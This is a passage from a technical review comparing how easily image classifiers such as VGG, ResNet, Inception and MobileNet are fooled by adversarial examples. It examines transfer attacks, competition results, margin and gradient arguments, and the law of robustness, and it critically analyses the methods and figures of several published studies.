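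The attacks on the second set may also have been too strong for a useful comparison of the networks. MobileNet's accuracy fell to 3.54% under Square Attack, and to the same figure when the researchers added random noise instead. The Arabic alphabet has 28 letters, so a network that gave the same letter for every image would be right about 3.57% of the time. The altered images probably kept too little information for MobileNet to do better than that.

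### Why the studies disagree about VGG

In Su and colleagues' comparison, no network more accurate than VGG16 was harder to fool, and that includes Inception-v3 and ResNet50. Rozsa and colleagues found the opposite for ResNets, and VGG also did badly in every study of query-based attacks that included it. The studies differ in batch normalisation, input size, weights and the attacker's goal, and any of these might explain the disagreement.

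Batch normalisation is unlikely to explain why VGG networks are easier to attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a VGG16 with batch normalisation, which the original design lacks. In their white-box study, Juraev and colleagues compared VGG networks with and without it, and found that it raised the success rate by 3.93 percentage points for FGSM, 0.63 for PGD and 1.80 for Carlini–Wagner. These effects are small compared with the drop from 73 queries on ResNet50 to 31 on VGG16. Attacks on VGG19 also needed little noise in the query-based study by Juraev and colleagues, and the network's parameter count (143,667,240) shows that it was the version without batch normalisation.

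Input size can explain only part of the disagreement. Su and colleagues divided ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels, which gave VGG an advantage over networks with 299×299 images. But VGG16 was also on the frontier for ℓ∞ distances, which they didn't divide. Larger images might still make a network easier to fool under an ℓ∞ limit, because the attacker can combine small changes to more values. But input size can't explain why Rozsa and colleagues found VGG16 weaker than the ResNets, since they gave every network 224×224 images.

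VGG's weights are also unlikely to explain the change in ranking. Su and colleagues took theirs from a TensorFlow collection, which, as far as is known, contained a conversion of the files VGG's designers had released, and Rozsa and colleagues probably used the same originals. But Su and colleagues tested version 2 of ResNet, which Google had trained separately, while Rozsa and colleagues tested the version its designers published. The ranking could therefore have changed because the ResNets differed, even if VGG stayed the same.

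The difference in the attacker's goal fits the pattern best. Su and colleagues measured distances for random target classes, while all the studies in which VGG did badly used untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack needs to reach only the nearest wrong class, but a random target may be far away. Suppose the nearest wrong class is at a distance of 1 for VGG16 and 2 for ResNet50, while a typical random class is at 8 for VGG16 and 5 for ResNet50. VGG16 would then be easier to fool with an untargeted attack and harder to fool with an attack aimed at a random class, so both rankings would be correct.

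Attack strength may also explain the different results, since it divides the studies in almost the same way. Su and colleagues used iterated gradient attacks, while Rozsa and colleagues followed a single direction and the query-based attacks had no access to gradients. These weaker methods may find most of the nearby adversarial examples for VGG but miss many for ResNets and Inception networks, which would make VGG look less robust relative to those networks than it is.

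A researcher could separate the two explanations by running PGD and Carlini–Wagner on fixed copies of VGG16 and ResNet50 at 224×224, both without a target and with random targets. If VGG16 needed smaller changes than ResNet50 only in the untargeted runs, the attack's goal would be the cause. If it needed larger changes in both, the weaker attacks would be the more likely cause.

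## How transfer attacks change the ranking

The attacks compared so far used the gradients or outputs of the network under test. A transfer attack normally uses neither, so its success rate depends on the source model as well as the network under test. A network can rank well or badly simply because of the source models a researcher chose.

### Running a transfer test

Suppose a researcher wants to know how easily examples computed on Inception-v3 fool MobileNet v1. The test could run as follows:

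1. Select the images that both networks classify correctly, say 600 out of 1,000.
2. Compute an adversarial example for each one on Inception-v3, within a fixed perturbation limit.
3. Convert the altered images from Inception-v3's 299×299 pixels to MobileNet's 224×224.
4. Convert the unaltered images in the same way and drop any that MobileNet now mislabels. If there are 30, then 570 remain.
5. Count how many of the 570 altered images MobileNet mislabels. If it mislabels 228, the transfer success rate is 40%.

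Without the fourth step, the count could include up to 30 images that MobileNet mislabels because of the conversion alone.

The conversion can also weaken the attack. Su and colleagues found that just resizing adversarial examples can greatly reduce their success on the victim model. One likely reason is that shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. If an attack changes four pixels in a row by +8, −8, +8 and −8, halving the image's width by averaging pairs cancels the changes.

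Su and colleagues therefore cropped the centre of the image when the victim took smaller inputs than the source, and added a white border when it took larger ones. This leaves the remaining perturbation intact, but a 224×224 crop keeps only 56% of a 299×299 image and may cut off part of the object. Either method treats victims unequally, because examples from Inception-v3 can be used unchanged on Inception-v4, which also takes 299×299 images, but must be converted for VGG16 and MobileNet.

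Resizing disrupts attacks enough to serve as a defence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference in which the organisers ran teams' attacks against teams' defences. The second-placed defence randomly resized and padded each image, sometimes flipped it, and averaged the predictions of an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 over 30 such versions. It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the network alone.

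An attacker who knows the victim's input size can avoid much of this loss by including the resizing in the gradient computation. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, did this for source models with different input sizes.

### How the sources change a victim's average

Researchers often average the attack success rate against a victim model over several source models. The table below uses invented rates to show how much the average depends on which sources they include.

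| Source | Success on ResNet101 | Success on VGG19 | Success on MobileNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80% | 30% | 35% |
| ResNet152 | 84% | 26% | 31% |
| VGG16 | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| MobileNet v1 | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| DenseNet-121 | 36% | 34% | 44% |
| **Average of all five** | **52%** | **42%** | **48%** |
| **Average without the two ResNets** | **32%** | **51%** | **58%** |

The same ResNet101 model looks the easiest to fool when the sources include two of its relatives, and the hardest when they don't. DenseNet-121 is the only source in the table unrelated to any of the victims, so its row gives the fairest comparison, although one source is a narrow basis for a ranking.

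One such reversal occurred in the competition. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose defence came fourth, computed adversarial examples on several sets of source models. Examples from one set fooled Inception-v3 on 100% of images and an adversarially trained Inception-v3 on 41%. Examples from another set fooled them on 26% and 100%, probably because that set included the adversarially trained network. Judging by the percentages, he seems to have used only 160 images, but sampling error can't explain differences this large.

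### What the 306 pairs showed

Su and colleagues tested all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 networks, with one network as the source of the adversarial examples and the other as the victim. Examples from VGG16 and VGG19 fooled networks from other families more often than examples from any other source did, for every attack, with or without a target class. Most other networks' examples transferred well only within their own family. With untargeted I-FGSM, transfer rates between ResNets of different depths were close to 100%, as they were within the DenseNet and VGG families.

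Su and colleagues suggest that VGG examples transfer widely because all the other designs are based on VGG's plain stack of convolutions, but they didn't test this. An attacker can use the family pattern to identify an unknown network by trying examples computed on several families and seeing which ones fool it most often.

The 18 networks included three ResNets but only one AlexNet, so averaging transfer success over all sources would make AlexNet look more robust. If transfer succeeded 100% of the time within a family and 40% of the time otherwise, ResNet50's average would be (2 × 100 + 15 × 40)/17, or 47%, and AlexNet's would be 40%, a seven-point difference caused entirely by the choice of networks.

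Transfer can also be asymmetric. Adversarial examples from VGG16 often fooled Inception-v2, but those from Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG. VGG16 may be the better source, so this doesn't prove that Inception-v2 is the weaker victim. A researcher can separate these two explanations by comparing victims only under the same source, and sources only on the same victim.

The perturbations in this experiment were large. The main I-FGSM results use an ε of 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do in the paper's formulas. The competition allowed at most 16 levels. Su and colleagues found the same advantage for VGG sources at 0.1 and 0.2, but even 0.1 is about 26 levels, so the near-100% rates within families may not hold for faint perturbations.

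### Why a stronger attack can transfer worse

Su and colleagues found that, among untargeted attacks, FGSM transferred best, followed by I-FGSM, EAD-L1 (a relative of Carlini–Wagner that also penalises the ℓ1 norm) and finally Carlini–Wagner. I-FGSM transferred better with fewer iterations. This ranking nearly reverses the order one would expect from white-box tests, in which iterated attacks and Carlini–Wagner do far better than single-step FGSM.

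The team that won both attack tracks of the competition explained this as overfitting. An iterated attack follows the source's gradient so closely that it exploits details peculiar to that network. The team's remedy was to add momentum to I-FGSM:

g₍ₜ₊₁₎ = μ · g₍ₜ₎ + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = x₍ₜ₎ + α · sign(g₍ₜ₊₁₎)

Here g is a running total of past gradients, μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and α is the step size. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm stops steps with large gradients from dominating the total. The attack ran for ten iterations with μ = 1 and α = ε/10.

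If the scaled gradient for one pixel value is +3, +2 and −1 over three steps, ordinary I-FGSM moves the value up, up and down. With momentum, the running total is 3, 5 and 4, so the value moves up all three times. Momentum thus keeps the attack from following a brief change of direction, which may be specific to the source model.

In the team's tests, targeted attacks with momentum did not transfer to other networks. Another team found that targeted examples made using a single source network made a different network predict the chosen class almost 0% of the time.

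### Checking whether the victim was also a source

A table of victim models can mix results from transfer attacks with results from direct attacks. Huang's untargeted attack in the competition had the following success rates at a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Victim | Was it among the sources? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Yes | 96.74% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 92.78% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Yes | 92.32% |
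| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | Yes | 87.36% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | Yes | 83.73% |
| Inception-v4 | No | 91.69% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained with three networks | No | 62.76% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained with four networks | No | 58.11% |

Huang computed the examples on an ensemble of seven networks that included both Inception-v3 and ResNet50, so the rates in the first two rows don't measure transfer to an unknown network. Inception-v3's higher rate therefore doesn't show that it is more vulnerable to transfer than ResNet50. Huang lists the source networks in the text, not in the table of results. Huang also chose which networks to include in the ensemble at each iteration, so the attack may have spent more steps on some of them than on others.

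The choice of images also favours Inception-v3. Huang drew 18,000 photographs that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, but did not check that ResNet50 had too. If ResNet50 mislabels 10% of the unaltered photographs, and the table includes those errors as successes, the attack's success rate on the images ResNet50 classified correctly is (92.78 − 10)/90, or 91.98%. The gap between the two networks would then grow from 4.0 points to 4.8.

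Being a source seems to have mattered most for the defended networks. Attack success rates were 84% and 87% for the adversarially trained networks that were among the sources, but 58% and 63% for those that weren't. Because these are different networks, differences in robustness may explain some of the gap. Inception-v4, which was not a source, was fooled about as often as ResNet50, perhaps because the ensemble included several networks related to Inception-v4.

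### A study in which larger victims look weaker

In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) transferred 14 attacks between 20 networks. The average success rate was lowest against SqueezeNet, at 68.02%, and highest against RegNet_X_32GF, a large convolutional network, at 87.26%. They conclude that transfer attacks are more likely to succeed on larger or more complex victim networks, contrary to the usual claim that light networks are easier to attack.

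Eight of the 20 networks also appear in the comparison by Su and colleagues, which gives their sizes and accuracies. The table lists the eight networks in order of accuracy. The two studies may have used different versions of the ResNets.

| Victim | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 accuracy | Reported transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60 | 56.9% | 70.94% |
| VGG19 | 144 | 71.1% | 77.61% |
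| VGG16 | 138 | 71.5% | 76.39% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.2 | 74.9% | 82.74% |
| ResNet50 | 25.7 | 75.6% | 83.33% |
| DenseNet-169 | 14.4 | 76.1% | 85.03% |
| ResNet101 | 44.8 | 77.0% | 85.87% |
| ResNet152 | 60.6 | 77.8% | 86.70% |

The reported success rate doesn't follow parameter count, since VGG16 has 17 times as many parameters as DenseNet-121 but a lower rate. Klause and Bunzel call the VGG networks small, but they are small only in number of layers. The rate follows clean accuracy much more closely, with only the two VGGs out of order.

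Klause and Bunzel don't state their dataset, their perturbation limits or the denominator of their success rates. The networks come from torchvision, PyTorch's collection of vision models, so the weights were probably trained on ImageNet. Counting images that a network misclassified before the attack as successes can't explain the pattern, because it would raise the rates of the less accurate networks.

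Several of the results are hard to believe as success rates:

- Carlini–Wagner examples supposedly succeeded on 93% of images after transfer, but attacks averaged only 87% on the networks they were computed on.
- Targeted PGD transferred at 75% and untargeted PGD at 46%, although hitting one chosen class is harder than causing any error.
- The text gives a range of 75% to 92% across victims for untargeted PGD, which can't produce an average of 46%.
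- The 14 attack averages have a mean of 85%, while the 20 victim averages have a mean of 80%. The two should agree if every attack ran on every pair.

One possible explanation is that the transfer figures are the share of images the victim still classified correctly. Attacks that make very small changes, such as Carlini–Wagner, would then have the highest figures because they transfer worst, and accurate victims would have high figures because they make fewer errors. The ranking would also reverse, because attacks would have fooled SqueezeNet on 32% of images and RegNet_X_32GF on 13%. This is only an inference from the pattern, and Klause and Bunzel consistently describe the figures as success rates. The test is weak evidence for either ranking until someone reruns it with a stated denominator.

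The same doubt affects their finding about source models. AlexNet's examples had the highest reported transfer rate for 8 of the 14 attacks, and RegNet_X_32GF's had the lowest for 8. Klause and Bunzel conclude that simpler or smaller sources produce more transferable examples, and say this agrees with earlier work by Demontis and colleagues. That agreement is a reason to take the figures as labelled. Su and colleagues' results support only the part of the conclusion about simplicity, since the VGG networks have the most parameters of the 18 models they compared.

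The study mainly aimed to predict attack transfer between two networks from how similarly they respond to the same images. Similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, and none of the correlation methods showed a consistent link. A decision tree did predict the success rate of query-based attacks to within one percentage point in 74% of untargeted cases. But Klause and Bunzel also gave the tree each network's number of layers, which is almost enough to identify the network, so the tree may have learned each victim network's usual success rate instead of any effect of similarity.

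### Adding measures of image quality

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer attacks on four sets of medical images. It used four convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) and three transformers, and transferred examples only between networks of the same type. Among the convolutional networks, Inception-v3 was the most vulnerable, with attack success rates of 81.2% to 82.4% depending on the source network. ResNet50 was the least vulnerable, at 72.0% to 73.5%.

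Besides success rate, the researchers measured SSIM, the ℓ2 norm and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). These three measures can't change the ranking of victims because they compare the altered image with the original and don't involve the victim. An adversarial example generated on VGG16 has the same SSIM whether it is used against ResNet50 or Inception-v3. The measures are useful for comparing attacks that succeed equally often but differ in how visibly they alter the image.

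PSNR also adds little to the ℓ2 norm. With n pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(n / ‖δ‖₂²)

If every pixel value changes by 8/255, PSNR is 30.1 decibels, and doubling the change lowers it by 6 decibels. Curl and colleagues report a perfect negative rank correlation between PSNR and the ℓ2 norm. This follows from the formula, because PSNR always falls as the ℓ2 norm rises for images of the same size.

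Curl and colleagues' main finding is that success rate has almost no correlation with any of these measures. For convolutional victims, raising the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 32/255 increased transfer success only from 75.5% to 79.0%. They take this as evidence that success and perturbation size are separate aspects of an attack.

A simpler explanation is that many of the misclassifications counted as successes were ordinary errors. The networks had ImageNet weights and no further training on medical images. The researchers attacked the whole test set and counted every input that the victim misclassified afterwards. A network guessing at random among the five classes of their retina dataset is wrong 80% of the time without an attack. This would also explain why the choice of source changed each victim's rate so little. If so, the ranking mostly reflects how badly each network classified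 medical images, which it had not been trained on.

One of their attacks combines gradients from all the source models in the victim's group, which also serve as the victims. Its 92.3% "black-box" success rate is therefore probably not a transfer result unless they left the victim out of the sources each time, which they don't say they did.

### Light victims in recent tests

Most transfer tests give the attacker more help than a real attacker might have. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, reviewed the tests behind 18 attack methods and found that the source and victim networks nearly always shared training images and a list of classes. They argue that this overlap makes transfer rates higher than they would be against an unknown network.

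To remove this help, the researchers collected about two million images from Flickr and Google and trained source models, including MobileNet v3 and DenseNet-121, on small subsets of the classes. They then trained a separate network to generate perturbations that fooled these models, and tested the perturbations on ImageNet versions of ResNet50, VGG13 and MobileNet v2.

With sources that recognised only one class each, the victims' accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 to 20.5 percentage points, depending on the generator and its input noise. These averages combine the three victims, so they can't be used to rank MobileNet v2 against the heavier two. Drops in accuracy also aren't directly comparable with success rates.

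The 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, measured separate rates for a light and a heavy victim. I-FGSM examples from ResNet50 fooled the light network, MobileNet v2, slightly less often than the heavy one, VGG16, with a gap of 2.9 percentage points. The gap is too small to rank the two, since the tests used 1,000 images and the rates include images misclassified without an attack. But it doesn't support the idea that the lighter network is easier to fool by transfer.

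## Why a lighter network might be easier to fool

In direct attacks on ImageNet networks, MobileNets mostly did badly. But the much heavier VGG networks often did no better, and GoogLeNet resisted well with fewer than seven million parameters. Size is therefore only one possible explanation. The explanations are easier to compare if we split vulnerability into two parts: how far the correct class leads the others, and how fast an attacker can reduce that lead.

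### Margin and gradient

Let m be an image's margin and g the gradient of the margin, with one entry for each pixel value. If the network behaves linearly near the image, a change δ turns the margin into m + g·δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker does the most damage by moving every value by ε against the sign of its entry in g. This lowers the margin by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The label changes once the margin reaches zero, so

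minimum ℓ∞ distance ≈ m / ‖g‖₁

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ‖g‖₁ is 1,000. An image with a margin of 2 has a distance of about 0.002, or 0.5/255, and one with a margin of 8 has a distance of about 2/255. If the attack can change each pixel by at most 1/255, it succeeds on the first image and fails on the second. For ℓ2 distances, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient replaces the ℓ1 norm.

Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the first image's margin to 20 and ‖g‖₁ to 10,000, so the distance is still 0.5/255. Only the ratio of margin to gradient matters, so neither a wide margin nor a small gradient is a sign of robustness by itself.

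In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) use the gradient of the loss instead. To first order, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the ℓ1 norm of this gradient. Unlike the ratio, this norm depends on the scale of the logits. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that rescaling all the weights changes the cross-entropy but not the network's decisions.

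The linear estimate can fail in several ways:

- The gradient may change along the path, so that a step that looked sufficient falls short or a smaller one would have worked.
- A different wrong class may be closer than the runner-up. If the runner-up is 2 behind with a gradient norm of 1,000, and the third class is 3 behind with a norm of 3,000, the estimated distances are 0.5/255 and 0.25/255.
- Pixel values can't go below 0 or above 1, so the attacker can't make every move that the formula assumes.
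- A rounding step can make the gradient zero, and the estimated distance is then infinite.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the linear approximation on CIFAR-10, using PGD attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 brightness levels. They trained many copies of one convolutional network with different penalties and found that copies with the same average loss gradient were almost equally vulnerable. This is good evidence that the approximation works for small changes. But all the copies had the same architecture, so the approximation may work less well for comparing a MobileNet with a VGG.

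### Thinner margins

A small network usually fits its training data less closely than a large one. More photographs may therefore lie barely on the correct side of a decision boundary, where a small change is enough to move them across. Ozbulak and colleagues found a moderate correlation between narrow margins and easy attacks, which fits this idea, but they compared images rather than networks.

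A closer fit can also make the gradients larger, which weakens this explanation. Suppose a small network has a typical margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 500, and a large one has a margin of 8 and a norm of 4,000. The small network's distance is about 1/255 and the large one's is about 0.5/255, even though its margin is four times as large.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw something like this when they kept training networks after the training loss reached its minimum. Test accuracy improved a little more, but the networks became much easier to fool, because the last few points of accuracy required considerably larger gradients. The loss gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. This adds to the doubt about the 2016 finding by Rozsa and colleagues that more accurate networks are more robust, since they attacked only training images.

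Margins also depend on the training recipe. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that the usual recipe for Inception-v3 includes label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than the full probability. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The network matches this target at a margin of ln(9,001), or about 9.1, and a wider margin increases the loss. Without smoothing, a wider margin always reduces the loss, so two networks of the same size can have very different margins.

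### The law of robustness

A small network may also lack the capacity to represent a smooth function, one whose output changes slowly as the image changes. Smoothness is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the ℓ2 distance between two inputs. If a network's margin has Lipschitz constant L, no change with ℓ2 norm below m/L can fool the network on an image with margin m.

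Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on this constant. For a function with p parameters that fits n training examples with d input values each,

L ≥ order of √(nd/p)

The bound leaves out logarithmic factors, and a factor for how closely the function fits the data. It rests on these assumptions:

- The output changes smoothly with the parameters, and no parameter is extremely large.
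- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all of them. A mixture of several such groups is also allowed.
- The labels contain noise that nobody could predict from the input, and the function fits the training labels more closely than this noise should permit. In other words, it has memorised some of the noise.

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. Because of isoperimetry, a smooth function can't output +1 on a large share of the inputs and −1 on another large share. The smaller share has probability at most about e^(−d/L²), so the chance that the function fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters effectively contains about eᵖ distinct functions, so the chance that at least one of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). That chance is tiny unless p is at least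 nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

By this formula, quadrupling the number of parameters halves the lower bound. MobileNet v2 has 3.5 million parameters and VGG16 has 138 million, so the bound is about 6.3 times higher for MobileNet v2. But having enough parameters is necessary for smoothness, not sufficient, so VGG16's actual constant may be far above its bound and could even exceed MobileNet v2's.

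Bubeck and Sellke also show that about n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit. Their construction stores every training example with its label and places a smooth bump around each. Nothing in ordinary training favors such a function, so a large network can have enough parameters for a smooth fit and still not learn one. VGG's poor results under untargeted attacks are therefore compatible with the law.

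The law may not even apply to the lightest networks, because it covers only functions whose training error is below the noise level. Kurakin and colleagues observed that the best ImageNet networks of 2016 typically still had high training error. The smallest MobileNet, which mislabels more than half of the test images, very probably doesn't fit its training labels that closely. Bubeck and Sellke mention that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level similarly avoids the law.

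Applying the law to ImageNet also requires a guess at the effective dimension, since photographs don't vary freely in every pixel. Bubeck and Sellke assumed 14 million images and a dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. They estimated that a good robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but called the exercise highly speculative. The networks compared here were trained on about 1.28 million images, which lowers the estimate to about 2.6 billion parameters at a dimension of 2,000. At a dimension of 40, which Bubeck and Sellke also cite, the estimate falls to 51 million. VGG16 has more parameters than that and ResNet50 has fewer, so whether a given network is too small under the law can depend on the dimension chosen.

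Later work has extended the law but not removed this problem. The original theorem covers squared error and a single output. In *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024) extended it to cross-entropy and many classes. Their general bound divides by the number of classes, which makes it much weaker for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although they also derive a stronger bound for cross-entropy.

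In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped the assumption about the inputs and obtained a bound of order √(n/p). Without the factor of √d, the bound is about 45 times lower at a dimension of 2,000. They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for any kind of function. With 1.28 million images, n^(1/d) is 1.4 at a dimension of 40 and 1.0001 at a dimension of 150,528. This second bound doesn't depend on p, so it can't explain any difference between large and small networks.

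The law concerns the fit to training data, but attack success rates are measured on new images. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two by proving that a smooth function that has memorised noise must do worse under attack on new data than on its training data. Suppose the noise level is 0.10, the squared training error is 0.04, and the attacker can shift the output by at most 0.05. The training error under attack is then at most (0.2 + 0.05)², or 0.0625, while the error on new data is at least 0.10. Smoothness around the training images therefore does not guarantee high robust accuracy.

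### Reasons to expect the opposite

Small changes to an image can grow as they pass through a network. If each layer can enlarge a change by up to 10%, 16 layers can enlarge it about 4.6 times and 53 layers about 156 times. This growth depends on the number of layers, and light networks often have many. The argument therefore implies that MobileNet v2, with 53 layers, is easier to fool than VGG16, with 16, although people usually cite the argument as a reason to distrust big networks.

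Both figures are upper limits, which a network reaches only if the direction each layer amplifies most is also the one the next layer amplifies most. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in plain feedforward networks with freshly initialised weights, the typical gradient norm doesn't depend on the number of layers or their arrangement. Engineers choose the initial weights so that signals keep about the same strength from layer to layer, and this keeps the strength of the gradients about the same too. The proof doesn't cover shortcut connections or trained weights.

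Tests on trained networks also give little support to the idea that depth makes networks easier to fool. In the white-box study by Juraev and colleagues, attacks succeeded less often as VGG grew from 11 to 19 layers. The layer count rose by 73% but the parameter count by only 8%, so depth is a more likely cause than size. Top-5 accuracy also rose, from 88.75% to 90.82%, and may have contributed.

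Another argument is that accuracy can make a network easier to fool. A network that must tell similar dog breeds apart may learn to use faint details of fur, which an attacker can alter with a very small change. Su and colleagues suggest that this could explain the trade-off they found between accuracy and robustness. But they found the same trade-off when they targeted the least likely class. In WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts behind ImageNet's labels, 96.6% of these targets were more than five steps from the true class, so confusion between similar breeds can't explain those results. Accurate networks might still rely on other details that are easy to alter.

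Extra width may also have drawbacks. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) reports that wider adversarially trained networks did worse on the part of the training objective meant to keep predictions stable under attack.

### Building blocks

MobileNets differ from the heavier networks in their components as well as their size. Depthwise convolutions are the most obvious component that could make them easier to fool. An ordinary 3×3 convolution with 256 input channels sums 2,304 inputs for each output, while a depthwise one sums only nine, so a single disturbed input makes up a larger share of the sum. But standard initialisation gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, and in the theorem by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues the two effects cancel. Training could change this, but the earlier results for Xception, which also uses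 depthwise convolutions, suggest that it doesn't necessarily do so.

Juraev and colleagues credit the lower success rates against MobileNet v3 partly to its hard-swish activation function, which they say avoids the saturation of ReLU. The formula gives this explanation little support. Like ReLU, hard-swish is flat for some negative inputs, since it is zero below −3, and it equals its input above 3. Just below 3 its slope reaches 1.5, whereas ReLU's slope never exceeds 1, so hard-swish can amplify some changes in its input that ReLU would not.

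They also credit the squeeze-and-excitation modules with suppressing irrelevant features. Each module uses the whole image to compute a weight for each channel, then multiplies the channel by that weight. This could suppress a disturbance, but an attacker can also change the weights by altering the image.

Batch normalisation slightly raised the attack success rates against VGG, and Juraev and colleagues suggest gradient masking as a possible cause. But gradient masking would more likely lower the success rate of a white-box attack than raise it. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, and an engineer can merge both constants into the preceding convolution without changing any output. It therefore adds no capacity to the finished network, so it can affect robustness only by leading training to different weights.

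The way a network shrinks its grid could also affect how easily it is fooled. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that replacing strided convolutions, which skip positions, with average pooling made the gradients smaller. MobileNet uses strided convolutions, while VGG uses max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small square.

### Input size

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to the number of input values, d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d. For a single unit connected to every pixel value, standard initialisation gives weights with an average size of about 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack can shift every value by ε, and the effects add up, so the output changes by about ε × d × 1/√d, or ε√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds at initialisation for fully connected and convolutional networks.

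To test it after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained networks with the same number of parameters at every size and attacked them with PGD. The average gradient norm grew in proportion to √d and the networks became easier to fool, while clean accuracy stayed the same. The dependence on size was much the same for photographs from 12 merged ImageNet classes at several resolutions. These experiments are strong evidence that input size affects robustness independently of parameter count.

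More pixels don't have to make a network weaker, though. If four copies replace each pixel and the network averages them, the gradient for each copy is a quarter of the original. The gradient's total ℓ1 norm stays the same, so the ℓ∞ distance doesn't change. Standard training evidently didn't produce this solution.

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized digits and CIFAR-10 images and also found that larger inputs generally made networks easier to fool. At very small sizes, however, most attacks became more successful again and clean accuracy fell, which they suspect was due to overfitting. Networks with more classes were also easier to fool, which is another reason not to apply results from ten-class datasets to ImageNet.

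For square images, √d is proportional to the side length. If margins are equal, a network with 299-pixel images should have an ℓ∞ distance about 25% smaller than one with 224-pixel images, and a network with 128-pixel images should have one 75% larger. Inception-v3's larger input should therefore make it easier to fool, so input size can't explain why the white-box attacks fooled it less often than the MobileNets. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, the smallest MobileNets also had an advantage because their images were only 128 and 160 pixels wide.

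### Accuracy and the training recipe

A less accurate network is likely to have more images just above a margin of zero as well as more below it. Suppose, for example, that two networks have equal gradient norms and normally distributed margins with the same spread. One classifies 78% of images correctly and the other 71%, about the accuracies of Inception-v3 and MobileNet v1. An attack that succeeds on 73% of the first network's correctly classified images would succeed on about 79% of the second's.

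Lower accuracy alone could therefore produce a gap in the expected direction. However, the gap of six percentage points is far smaller than the 24 points that Juraev and colleagues found between Inception-v3 and MobileNet v2. They also used only images that every network classified correctly, which should reduce the effect of accuracy. The six-point estimate depends on an assumed normal distribution, but it suggests that accuracy doesn't fully explain their result.

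Differences in training are harder to rule out, because people usually download ImageNet networks that different groups trained with different settings. Kurakin and colleagues varied some of these settings while adversarially training Inception-v3. Turning off label smoothing, dropout (which randomly disables units during training) or both lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points and raised accuracy on adversarial examples by 1 to 1.5 points. Reducing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered both accuracies. These effects may differ under standard training.

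The amount of training data can also change the result. Sun and colleagues trained the same network on larger and larger sets, adding artificial images from a generative model once the real ones ran out. As the sets grew, attacks on correctly classified images succeeded more often at first, then less often, until they almost always failed.

Sun and colleagues interpret the final stage as real robustness because the networks contained no defence that could hide the gradients, but their measurements suggest it may not be. The gradients had almost vanished because the softmax probabilities were close to 0 and 1, and very large logits can cause this without moving any image away from a decision boundary. The success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the logits directly, also kept rising for longer than that of the other attacks as the amount of data increased. The early decline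 in robustness is more convincing evidence that the amount of data matters, since masked gradients would not make attacks succeed more often.

### Changing the size of one network

Comparing networks of the same design avoids many of these problems. Kurakin and colleagues used standard training for both Inception-v3 and a deeper version with two more Inception modules. They attacked all 50,000 validation images with a single gradient step towards the least likely class. The table gives the networks' accuracies and, in brackets, the success rates estimated from the drop in accuracy.

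| Perturbation limit (brightness levels) | Inception-v3 | Deeper version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 30.8% (60.7%) | 33.5% (57.4%) |
| 4 | 27.2% (65.3%) | 30.0% (61.9%) |
| 8 | 27.2% (65.3%) | 30.0% (61.9%) |
| 16 | 29.5% (62.4%) | 31.6% (59.8%) |

The attack succeeded about three percentage points less often on the deeper network at every limit. Sampling error is only about half a point with so many images, and the two networks have almost the same clean accuracy. But two training runs of the same design might also differ by a few points, and the attack is weak. Its success rate drops when the limit rises from 8 to 16, which would never happen with a perfect attack. An iterated version at the limit of 16 reduced the ordinary Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.7%.

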